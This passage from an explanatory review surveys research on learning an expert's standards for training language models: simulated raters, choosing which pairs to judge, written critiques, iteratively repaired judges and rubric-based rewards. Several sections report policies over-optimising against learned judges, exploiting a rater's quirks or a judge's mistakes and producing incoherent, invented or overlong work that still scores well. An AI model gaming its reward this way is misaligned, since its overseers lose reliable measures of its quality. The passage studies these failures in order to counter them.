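It also used a reward model in place of human raters. Google had based this model on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, and trained it on real human choices. The reward model scored the two answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, which was used to draw a choice at random. The learned judge therefore assumed exactly the right formula for the rater's errors, whereas human raters' errors might not follow that formula. The simulated rater also never got tired, changed its standards or had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

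The same simulated rater supplied the final win rates, so a policy that exploited one of its quirks would have appeared to improve. Asghari and colleagues argue that a rater much larger than the policy makes choices complex enough for the results to apply to people. This addresses the concern that the rater was too simple, but the rater could still have been too consistent.

The preferences were also general. To show how the policy improved, the team chose a multiple-choice problem about walking speed, which a program could have graded. The offline policy got it wrong and the new one got it right.

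### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method, with a million choices, would match offline training with a billion. This thousandfold gain comes from fitting a curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The gain is the number of offline choices needed to match the win rate of n choices with the new method, divided by n. If b₁ is the exponent for the new method and b₂ the exponent for offline training, the formula implies that the gain is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

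The projection therefore depends on the ratio of two fitted exponents. If the gain at 20,000 choices is exactly ten, reaching 1,000 at a million choices means growing a hundredfold while the number of choices grows fiftyfold, which requires a ratio of about 2.2. At a million choices, the gain would still be ten if the exponents were equal, about 230 with a ratio of 1.8, and about 3,500 with a ratio of 2.5.

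The training data stop at 200,000 prompts. The projection extends to a million choices, which is five times as many, and to a billion for offline training, which is 5,000 times as many. The offline half of the projection is therefore more speculative.

The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as the data grow, which cannot be true for every prompt in the set. If the original model already gives the correct one-word answer about the lettuce, the best possible policy will give the same answer, and the rater will have no preference. Both curves must therefore level off below 100%. If the offline curve levels off first, no number of offline choices will match the new method, and the ratio becomes meaningless. If the new method levels off while offline training is still improving, the gain shrinks.

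The tenfold gain was measured, though with a simulated rater, while the thousandfold gain is a forecast that nobody has tested. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold, on much narrower ranges of prompts. These figures are hard to compare with the tenfold gain, because a saving over offline training has a different baseline from a saving over random pairs within online training.

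### Uncertain pairs, close calls and obvious ones

Other recent studies reach different conclusions about which pairs are worth judging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which two answers to judge, using answers from 30 language models to each prompt in a large collection. A language model gave the verdicts instead of people. The team trained a reward model and, separately, a policy on each resulting dataset. They trained the policy with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses the preference pairs directly, without a reward model. The table shows how much each rule improved on the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on one benchmark for the reward model. Benchmark scores range from 0 to 1.

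| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain verdict | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a tiny model's, with no verdict | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for training the policy. It was slightly better for the reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just under the 0.02 the team treats as significant. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked well for both. The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

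The last rule in the table used no verdicts. It paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. This rule produced the best policy but the worst reward model.

A verdict on an obvious pair carries almost no information, but the policy can still learn a great deal from the two answers, which contain thousands of tokens. DPO trains it to write more like the good answer and less like the bad one. This is useful for someone who wants a better general assistant, but it is a poor way to learn an expert's judgement, because a strong model can already predict her verdicts on obvious pairs. Her verdicts will be harder to predict where her standard differs from common opinion.

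This may also explain why uncertain pairs helped Asghari and colleagues. Their method trains the judge on the uncertain pair, but trains the policy on both that pair and the answers the judge scores highest and lowest. The rater spends time on the hard comparisons, and the policy still gets examples with a large gap in quality.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. The Bradley-Terry formula partly supports this. If the expert prefers plan A with probability p, the information her verdict gives about the difference between the two plans' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.05 when p is 95%. If plan A is safer, plan B is clearer and she rates them about equally, her choice helps show how she weighs safety against clarity. But two nearly identical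 plans are also close to a tie, and choosing between them shows little about what she values.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also favour fairly even matches. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records, and adds a rule that estimates the information gain of each pairing. It beat the other methods they compared when labels were limited.

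Close calls are useful only if the expert can judge them reliably. If an ensemble is evenly split over a difficult pair and the expert is right 60% of the time on pairs like it, her verdict carries at most 0.03 bits of information. Suppose that on an easier pair, 90% of the judges choose plan A, 10% choose plan B, and she is right 95% of the time. Her verdict then carries about 0.30 bits, ten times as much, even though it is largely predictable from the judges' votes. Baig and colleagues kept close calls like the first pair out of their benchmark by requiring a two-point gap. An ensemble that assumes the expert's error rate is the same on every pair will keep selecting the pairs on which her verdicts are least informative.

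Selection can also fail to help when the rater is consistent. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in an online version of DPO, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters and other AI models as raters. The method picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit score. The win rate was almost no better than with random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. A developer could accept that delay if selection reduced the number of expert verdicts needed, since experts cost far more than extra computing, but it did not do so in this test.

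The exception was Gemma-2B, the most fragile model, when trained to avoid harmful answers. With random pairs, it lost about 10 to 12 points of accuracy on general benchmarks, depending on the rater, and the loss varied enormously from run to run. It lost almost no accuracy with selected pairs. So selection may protect against a bad run even when it doesn't raise the average.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which had no separate learned judge. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a judge, and it did much worse than their version with one. The two studies are therefore compatible, because choosing pairs may help only when a judge's uncertainty can guide the choice.

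### What happens with human raters

Zhou and Biyik compared selection with simulated and human raters, but on robot tasks instead of language. They fitted judges for 12 simulated control tasks with 68 comparisons each, using five methods of estimating uncertainty. When a program supplied the verdicts from the task's true score, with some deliberate errors, three of the five methods, including the ordinary ensemble, learned significantly faster from chosen pairs than from random ones. Zhou and Biyik's own method learned faster than the ensemble, but its gain from choosing pairs was not statistically significant.

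When they then used verdicts from crowd workers, none of the five methods did better with chosen pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the verdicts well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels mixed people with different preferences, which their methods cannot represent. If so, selection could make matters worse. When raters disagree about a kind of pair, the judges may remain uncertain about it however many verdicts they receive, and the method will keep choosing those pairs. Relying on one expert would avoid this problem, but the model would then learn that one person's taste.

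In a separate test with simulated verdicts, some judges predicted preferences much better than others, but the policies trained on their scores performed about equally well.

This failure doesn't settle whether choosing pairs would help with experts, because crowd workers watching robots are a poor guide to how specialists would judge research plans. But the language-model experiments by Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues all used models as raters. With human experts, the case for learning online is much stronger than the case for choosing pairs, since Christiano and colleagues found that online collection mattered even on simple tasks, while choosing pairs sometimes made results worse.

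A developer who chooses pairs should still show the expert some random ones. The chosen pairs are unusual by design, so a judge's accuracy on them doesn't indicate its accuracy on the policy's ordinary output. The developer can use the random pairs to measure that accuracy and to check whether choosing pairs reduces the number of verdicts needed.

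## Learning from the expert's written feedback

An expert's choice between two research plans gives the model at most one bit of information, however carefully the developer selected the pair. The expert usually knows why she prefers one plan, and if she writes the reason down, the model may learn much more without her having to read more plans.

A single score can stand for very different opinions. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two reviews, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both reviews might become a score of 0.8, and that score alone doesn't indicate whether the policy should cut words or correct its spelling.

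Suppose an expert gives a research plan 40 out of 100. With 101 possible values, the score carries at most 6.7 bits of information, and the judge needs many scores to work out what the low ones have in common. If the expert adds that the first experiment would give the same result whether or not the idea is right, the judge can look for that fault in plans on other topics, including plans with a long list of baselines. In the toy problem with a million possible standards, a sentence like this could rule out nearly all of them, while a choice could rule out half.

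Written feedback helps only if the model understands it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking models to remove up to three specific words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive ones. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and smaller ones about 1%. Written feedback therefore works by elicitation, with the model relying on its pretraining to interpret the expert's few words. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters have since become good enough for most of the experiments described below.

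A model given more information per verdict does not necessarily learn faster. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that learn from language, concludes that it is still unclear when written feedback improves sample efficiency. It also warns that a model trained to act on criticism may learn to act on mistaken criticism too.

### A hundred pieces of human feedback

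Scheurer and colleagues then trained a model with feedback they wrote themselves. They took 100 posts from the discussion site Reddit, had InstructGPT summarise each one, and wrote comments on what was wrong with the summary. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions of each summary based on the comments. They used a second model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to pick the revision closest in meaning to the feedback. They then trained GPT-3 to write the chosen revisions from the posts alone.

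On 100 new posts, human evaluators preferred this model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points. The feedback probably helped, but the test was too small to show by how much. The revisions are better evidence, since evaluators preferred them to the original summaries 67% of the time. Of the revisions written with the feedback, 72% incorporated at least one point from it, compared with 15% of those InstructGPT wrote without seeing it.

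In this method, each comment improves one training example, so the expert has to write a comment for every output she wants to correct. Ye and Benton instead used written feedback to improve the learned judge, which could then grade any number of outputs.

### Training until the judge fails

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human experts, fitted smaller judges to its choices and trained policies against those judges. Over-optimisation appeared as a policy moved further from its starting point. Larger judges and more data improved the result but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

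Ye and Benton expect the judge to fail, so their method repairs it each time it does. The expert grades a first batch of outputs, and the team uses the graded outputs to build a judge. The policy trains against the judge until over-optimisation begins. The team then stops training, collects the expert's feedback on outputs from the current policy, updates the judge and resumes training. In the earlier example, the expert would now comment on the plans with fifteen baselines, and the judge could learn from her comments that the baselines were not what she had liked.

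They tested the method on two tasks, and in both a larger language model played the expert. In the first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a detailed critique of each story and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. They instructed Claude to demand logical coherence and discourage clichés and explicit philosophical musing, but gave it no preference about themes.

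In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received a short proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to describe an experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week, with a computing budget of $30,000 a month, and explain why it was the best choice. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 0 meant a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 a plan by a median alignment researcher and 100 a plan by a world-class researcher.

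The table shows how much of the performance gap each method recovered and how much it reduced the number of expert grades needed, compared with about 100,000 for direct training.

| How the policy's work was graded | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the expert, every output | 100% | 100% |
| By a prompted judge with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| By a prompted judge updated with expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
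| By a fine-tuned judge, smaller budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | Not separately reported |
| By a fine-tuned judge, full recovery | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

A *prompted judge* learns only from the text that developers give it. Ye and Benton tried giving it examples that the expert had graded. They also had a language model compare the judge's assessments with the expert's and write a rubric to bring the two closer together. For the stories, these methods raised the recovered share from 8% to about a third with roughly 2,000 expert grades. For the research plans, the methods did no better than the judge with no expert feedback, even with the expert's work on some 3,000 plans. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from such explicit guidance.

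A *fine-tuned judge* learns by changing its weights as it trains on the expert's full response to each output, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. For the stories, the setting with the most data started with 20,000 graded stories, added 10,000 after every 800 training steps, and recovered the whole gap. Two smaller settings started with 9,000 and 3,000 stories and added 4,500 and 1,500 respectively after every 500 steps. Both recovered only about 80% of the gap, partly because training became unstable in later rounds. For the research plans, starting with 3,000 graded plans and adding 1,500 after every 250 steps was enough to recover the whole gap.

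Most of the reduction in expert grading comes from how much the judge grades between updates. For the stories, each training step used eight on each of eight topics, so the judge graded 64 × 500 = 32,000 stories over 500 steps. In the setting with the least expert grading, the expert then graded 1,500 stories before the next round.

However, the first batch cannot be very small. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of the expert's responses made it agree with the expert less. Agreement improved only with a larger batch and repeated passes over it, and Ye and Benton estimate that between the low thousands and about 10,000 responses are needed. Their most effective method still learned from far fewer verdicts than direct training did.

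They ran each method only once or twice. They report that results differed more between methods than between repeated runs, but that runs on identical data still varied considerably. This evidence is enough to tell 8% from 80%, but a difference of a few points could be chance.

### Explanations without scores, and scores without explanations

To find out what the written feedback contributed, Ye and Benton trained a scalar reward model on the story scores alone. They gave it as many graded stories as the judge had in the most expensive setting, where the judge recovered the whole gap. The policy still began to over-optimise against the reward model within 200 training steps in every round. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but that agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps.

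This is good evidence that a scalar reward model is a poor way to use an expert's grades in this setting, but it doesn't isolate the value of her explanations. The judge trained on full responses received her critiques and also wrote an assessment before giving each score, while the judge trained on scores did neither. Some of the difference may come from writing the assessment, which gives the judge more computation per story and a chance to identify faults. A fairer test would train a judge to write its own assessments while giving it only the expert's scores. Whether the judge that wrote assessments had learned the expert's reasons is a separate question.

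In a second test, the team removed the scores and kept the explanations. They showed the judge a story with the expert's critique and asked it to write its own assessment and score. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining assessments from the story alone. This technique is called *context distillation* because the judge learns to work without information that was in its prompt. It also lets the judge learn from its own wording, and the team could make up to three assessments from each critique.

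Judges given only the critique did as well as judges also given the expert's deliberation and score. Both recovered about 80% of the gap, starting from 3,000 stories. If this holds for human experts, they could comment on work without deciding whether it deserves 62 or 65, which people find hard to do consistently. But Claude's critiques were long and specific, and a busy specialist's notes might not make clear how good she thought the work was.

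Choosing which outputs the expert graded made no difference, which fits the mixed results for choosing pairs, but collecting feedback throughout training did. Ye and Benton used the judge from each successive round to train a new policy. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, but after several hundred training steps the later judges agreed with the expert much better than the earlier ones. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap. The judge from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later judges were better because they had learned from stories written after training had begun, and the improvement carried over to a policy they had never graded.

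### Measuring whether a judge will hold up

The only direct way to test for over-optimisation is to ask the expert to grade the policy's current work. A developer with a human expert must either pay for these checks or set the length of each round in advance, as Ye and Benton did for their fine-tuned judges.

They also looked for a way to compare judges without a full training run, and settled on the correlation between the judge's advantages and the expert's. If A is an output's advantage over its group, as in GRPO, and σ the spread of the advantages in that group, the measure is:

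ρ = average over prompts of [ mean(A_expert × A_judge) / (σ_expert × σ_judge) ]

Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 60, 50, 50 and 40. A judge that gives them 90, 80, 80 and 70 scores every story 30 points too high, but its advantages are the same as the expert's (+10, 0, 0 and −10). The correlation is 1, and training on either set of scores would change the policy in the same way. A judge that gives 80, 80, 60 and 60 has advantages of +10, +10, −10 and −10. Its correlation with the expert is 0.71, because it scores one average story as high as the best and the other as low as the worst.

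Correlating raw scores across all topics can be misleading. If the expert and the judge both score ghost stories higher than romances, their scores will be correlated even if the judge cannot tell a good ghost story from a bad one. Training compares stories only with others on the same topic, so the policy would learn nothing from such a judge.

The argument for the measure starts from what one training step does. To a first approximation, the step changes each output's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage for it. The expert's average score then changes by:

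change in expert's score ≈ η × average(R_expert × A_judge)

R_expert is the expert's score for an output, and η is the step size. The average is positive whenever the two sets of advantages are positively correlated on average, so training against the judge should raise the expert's score.

In practice, a positive correlation often did not lead to a higher expert score, and Ye and Benton found rounds in which the score fell. Their estimate almost always predicted an improvement, even while the policy was getting worse. They suggest that a policy improves gradually but can suddenly start producing incoherent, invented or overlong work, which makes the expert's score collapse. The correlation also describes only the outputs on which they measured it, and it declines as training continues, faster for judges that are easier to exploit.

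Even so, the measure was useful for choosing between judges built in similar ways, since those with higher correlations tended to train better policies. But a clean measurement takes around 1,000 expert grades, two-thirds of the 1,500 needed for a whole update in the setting that used the fewest.

### Other ways to learn from words

Written feedback can also help a policy when all its attempts at a prompt fail, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GOLF, in which a judge scores each attempt and writes a critique of it. GOLF shows the policy all its failed attempts at a prompt together, with their critiques, and asks for improved answers. If every original attempt failed, GOLF replaces one with an improved answer that succeeded,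 so the group has unequal scores and training can proceed. GOLF also trains the policy to improve answers, which makes later replacements better.

Huang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 7,500 prompts from ordinary conversations, where no program could check the answers. With GOLF, the Llama model averaged 50.2 on benchmarks of chat and creative writing, against 40.9 with the best alternative, and the Qwen model averaged 69.3, against 67.1. GOLF also matched the final performance of training on scores alone in fewer than half as many steps, which the researchers describe as a 2.2-fold gain in sample efficiency.

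The 2.2-fold saving is in training steps, not verdicts. At each step, the judge scores the improved answers as well as the original ones, which can double the number of verdicts. Most of the saving could therefore disappear when counted in verdicts, although the final performance would still be higher. This would matter a great deal if a specialist had to write the critiques, but it hardly matters when the judge is a model. Here, a large Qwen model supplied the scores and critiques, and GPT-4o graded the final results.

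Luo and colleagues avoid scores altogether in their main method. They train a policy to produce an answer when it is given the question and the feedback that the answer received. After training, the developer puts favourable feedback in front of a new question, and the policy writes the kind of answer that tends to receive it. They call this a *feedback-conditional policy*. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer o to a question x, given feedback c, is:

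π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

The first factor is how likely the original model was to write the answer, and the second is how likely a reviewer is to give it that feedback. Suppose the original model writes a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time. A reviewer calls the good answer "correct and concise" 80% of the time and the poor one 5% of the time. The products are 8% and 4.5%, so a policy asked for a "correct and concise" answer writes the good one 8 / (8 + 4.5) = 64% of the time.

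The policy does learn what the words mean. On a set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when given favourable feedback and 17.1% when given feedback that called the answer incoherent and incomplete. In a second stage, the policy answered new questions under favourable feedback, received fresh reviews and trained on those. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks was then 38.7, against 27.0 for the untrained model and 38.4 for GRPO trained on scores from the same reviewer. The reviewer scored it lower than the GRPO policy, though the two were about equally accurate, which suggests that the feedback-conditional policy was exploiting the reviewer less.

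So on these tasks, written feedback did about as well as numerical feedback, but no better. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the reviews, including 8,192 for each batch of answers in the second stage. The method also relied on an answer key more than its title implies, since the first stage selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. An earlier study with a similar approach, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024), did report a saving, matching a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on summarisation with 20% of the samples, though a language model wrote the feedback in some of that work too.

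The largest savings come from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA runs the model on a few problems and records what it did, along with any text the grading program produced, such as an error message. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new version does better on the same problems, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. GEPA then picks the next version to rewrite at random from those that are the best on at least one problem, because always revising the best overall version tends to stop producing improvements.

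On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO reached 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Most of GEPA's attempts went into comparing versions of the instructions. It reached its best results after learning from between 79 and 737 attempts.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, but this figure comes from an instruction-following test on which GRPO did slightly worse than the untrained model. GEPA used 678 attempts on that test and improved on the untrained model by less than two points. GRPO did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32. GEPA's advantage is clearest on tasks such as searching for documents in several stages, where a few sentences of advice can change what the model does.

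Learning through the prompt worked much better for GEPA than for Ye and Benton's judges. One likely reason is that GEPA's instructions only have to help a model do a task, and a reliable program checks whether they do. A prompted judge's instructions have to hold up over thousands of training steps, during which the policy being trained benefits from any mistake in them. All six of GEPA's tasks had automatic scores. The team proposes that human graders' written explanations could replace the program's messages, but did not test this.

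### From model experts to human experts

Models wrote nearly all the feedback in these experiments, except in the early work on summaries. Three features of Ye and Benton's set-up may have made the model expert's standard easier to learn than a person's. First, the judge began with the same grading instructions as the expert, and these described much of the standard. A human expert has no such text unless she writes one, for instance as a rubric. Second, in the research task, the policy and the expert belonged to the same family of models and may have shared ideas about good research that a human specialist would dispute. Third, the expert could grade thousands of outputs without tiring, although its comments and scores varied.

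The number of grades needed is also a practical obstacle. Even a tenfold reduction from 100,000 plans would leave about 10,000 to grade. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study took six minutes per plan. At that rate, 10,000 plans would take 1,000 hours, and critiques as detailed as Claude's would take longer to write. The policy could not begin training until the first batch of 3,000 was graded, which would take 300 hours.

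No one seems to have published a repetition of Ye and Benton's experiments with human experts. The closest evidence on human feedback at scale comes from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the larger successor to the study with 100 comments. The researchers hired experienced annotators, who were not specialists, to work on 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, an annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important fault in a third and wrote an ideal summary. On a sample of the choices, annotators agreed with one another 70% of the time.

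As part of the original method in 2022, the team picked the revision closest in meaning to the feedback. This worked because they had written the feedback themselves and often described what the ideal summary would contain. The annotators wrote in many different ways, and with their feedback this rule did no better than picking revisions at random. The team instead asked a language model whether each revision had incorporated the feedback, and evaluators preferred the revisions chosen this way to random ones 56% of the time. A method that learns from one group's comments may therefore need changes before it works with another's, and Ye and Benton's judges learned from the comments of a single expert with fixed instructions.

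The rest of the method succeeded. Summaries improved steadily with more feedback. Training on the revised summaries worked at least as well as training on the annotators' own ideal summaries, so describing faults taught the model as much as showing it how to do the task.

The best results came from using the descriptions and the choices together. The team trained one model on the revisions and fitted a reward model to the annotators' choices. The first model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. Evaluators preferred the result to the annotators' own summaries 50.8% of the time. This was a much harder comparison than the one behind the 51% from 2022, since evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. An expert who has read two pieces of work closely enough to criticise them can say which is better in a few more seconds, so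 it makes sense to ask her for both the criticism and the choice.

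## Turning expert standards into reusable rubrics

An expert who comments on a thousand outputs will keep repeating the same points. She could instead list what a good answer contains and have a language model check every output against the list. The language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the policy's reward. Once she has written the list, checking another output takes compute but none of her time.

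Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a medical example. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because overly rapid correction is risky. A language model wrote this rubric from the reference answer:

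| Criterion, shortened | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids overcorrecting | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 |
| Gives only the full amount, without mentioning the risk | −1 |

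A common formula divides the points earned by the sum of the positive weights, which is 22 here:

score = Σ (weight × met) / Σ (positive weights)

"Met" is either 1 or 0. Suppose answer A calls the acidosis severe and urges caution, uses the patient's values, applies the formula and then recommends all 780 mEq. It earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9 points and scores 0.41. Answer B only recommends 150 mEq and explains that a partial correction is safer. It earns 5 + 4 = 9 points and also scores 0.41, although answer A would give the patient five times the recommended dose. Gunjal and colleagues used different weights in training, and with those B would score 0.49 and A 0.38.

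### One list per question or one for all

The bicarbonate rubric is useless for any other question. If a physician needed 20 minutes to write one like it, writing them for 5,000 questions would take her almost 1,700 hours. A general rubric, with criteria such as "the response is concise", might take a few days to write and test, however many questions it covers.

When Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list to every question, the policy did worse than with lists written for each question, because the general criteria missed what particular questions required. Specific criteria may also be easier to apply consistently. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, a 2026 study of simulated consultations, had two actors play the same patient in ten scenarios. Rankings of the physicians and AI systems were more consistent across the two actors with case-specific rubrics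 than with several broad ratings.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical answers, uses both kinds of criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. One of these is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

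A model does the grading, so its agreement with physicians matters. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 model answers, and measures agreement by *macro-F1*. For "met" marks, F1 combines the share that are right with the share of met criteria that the grader finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met" marks. If physicians mark 90% of criteria as met, a grader that marks everything as met agrees with them 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

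OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a published macro-F1 of 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000. Physicians also disagree, so a perfect score is not a fair target. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared groups of 90 and 45 physicians on 82,500 grading decisions and found "substantial but non-uniform" agreement. More importantly, the HealthBench check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so the grader's accuracy on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations could be higher or lower.

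### Training a policy on a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the GRPO algorithm used the grades to update the model. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000. GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10.

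| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge what a good answer looks like. A reference answer added 7.8 points, and the physicians' rubrics added another 3.1. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beats grading against a reference answer, but the margin in the table is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final policies, which may have inflated the scores.

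Still, the last two rows suggest that rubrics could cost less to produce. An expert could write one good answer, which she may find easier than anticipating every criterion, and a model could turn it into a rubric.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) needed even less from their experts in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The team, from the investment company Vanguard, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the search then found the answer, and explained each grade. The team condensed the explanations into one general rubric with four criteria: keeping the question's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2, for none, half or all of its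 weight, so marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 give a score of 0.75. The reward combines this score with an automatic score for the passages found.

Such a reward is *dense*, meaning that it can take many values instead of only pass or fail. With a pass/fail reward, only 6.5% of groups had the unequal scores that GRPO needs, compared with up to 44.6% with the combined reward. However, a graded automatic score achieved 41.4% without any rubric, so the experts contributed little to this part of the gain.

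They may have contributed more to query quality. The table shows how often the first three search results included a passage with the answer.

| Query | Answer in the first three results |
|---|---|
| The original question | 71.9% |
| Rewritten, after training on a pass/fail reward | 68.0% |
| Rewritten, after training on the graded automatic score | 71.9% |
| Rewritten, after training on that score and the rubric | 74.0% |

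The gain over the original question is two points. The reported six-point improvement is over a policy that did worse than leaving the question alone. The questions came from a general-knowledge dataset, and a non-expert might have listed the same four criteria. Bansal and colleagues did not train on a rubric written without the experts, so the experiment cannot show how much the 100 expert grades helped.

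### When a model writes the rubric

A model can also write rubrics without expert input. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model called ReVeR to write them from the task alone, and compared its lists with those that experts had written for the same tasks. For ordinary chat requests, ReVeR's lists included 31% of the experts' criteria, and 38% of its own criteria matched one of theirs. For tasks with detailed instructions, the figures were 47% and 48%. Two earlier rubric-writing models matched the experts less well. Two experts would not write identical lists either, so a 100% match is not achievable, but ReVeR missed more than half of the experts' criteria on both kinds of task, which makes it a poor substitute for an expert.

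Liu and Wang then trained ReVeR further, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to the answer that people preferred. Its rubrics now included only 27% of the experts' criteria for chat and 39% for detailed instructions. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Yet the judge picked the preferred answer about as often as before, going from 52.7% to 52.3% of the time for chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% for detailed instructions. A rubric can therefore predict verdicts about as well even as it moves away from the experts' criteria.

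A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) gave two judges pairs of answers in which the worse answer was more polished, along with rubrics that the judges' own base models had written. GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer, where guessing would give 50%.

| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu3-8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
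|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 based its ratings partly on whether a rubric separated the better answer from the worse one, which guarantees some of this difference. But the low-quality rubrics made the judges less accurate than they were with no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara trained judges to decide whether a rubric was misleading and ignore it if it was. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for the Tulu judge and from 74.7% to 78.5% for the Qwen judge.

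### What experts can put into words

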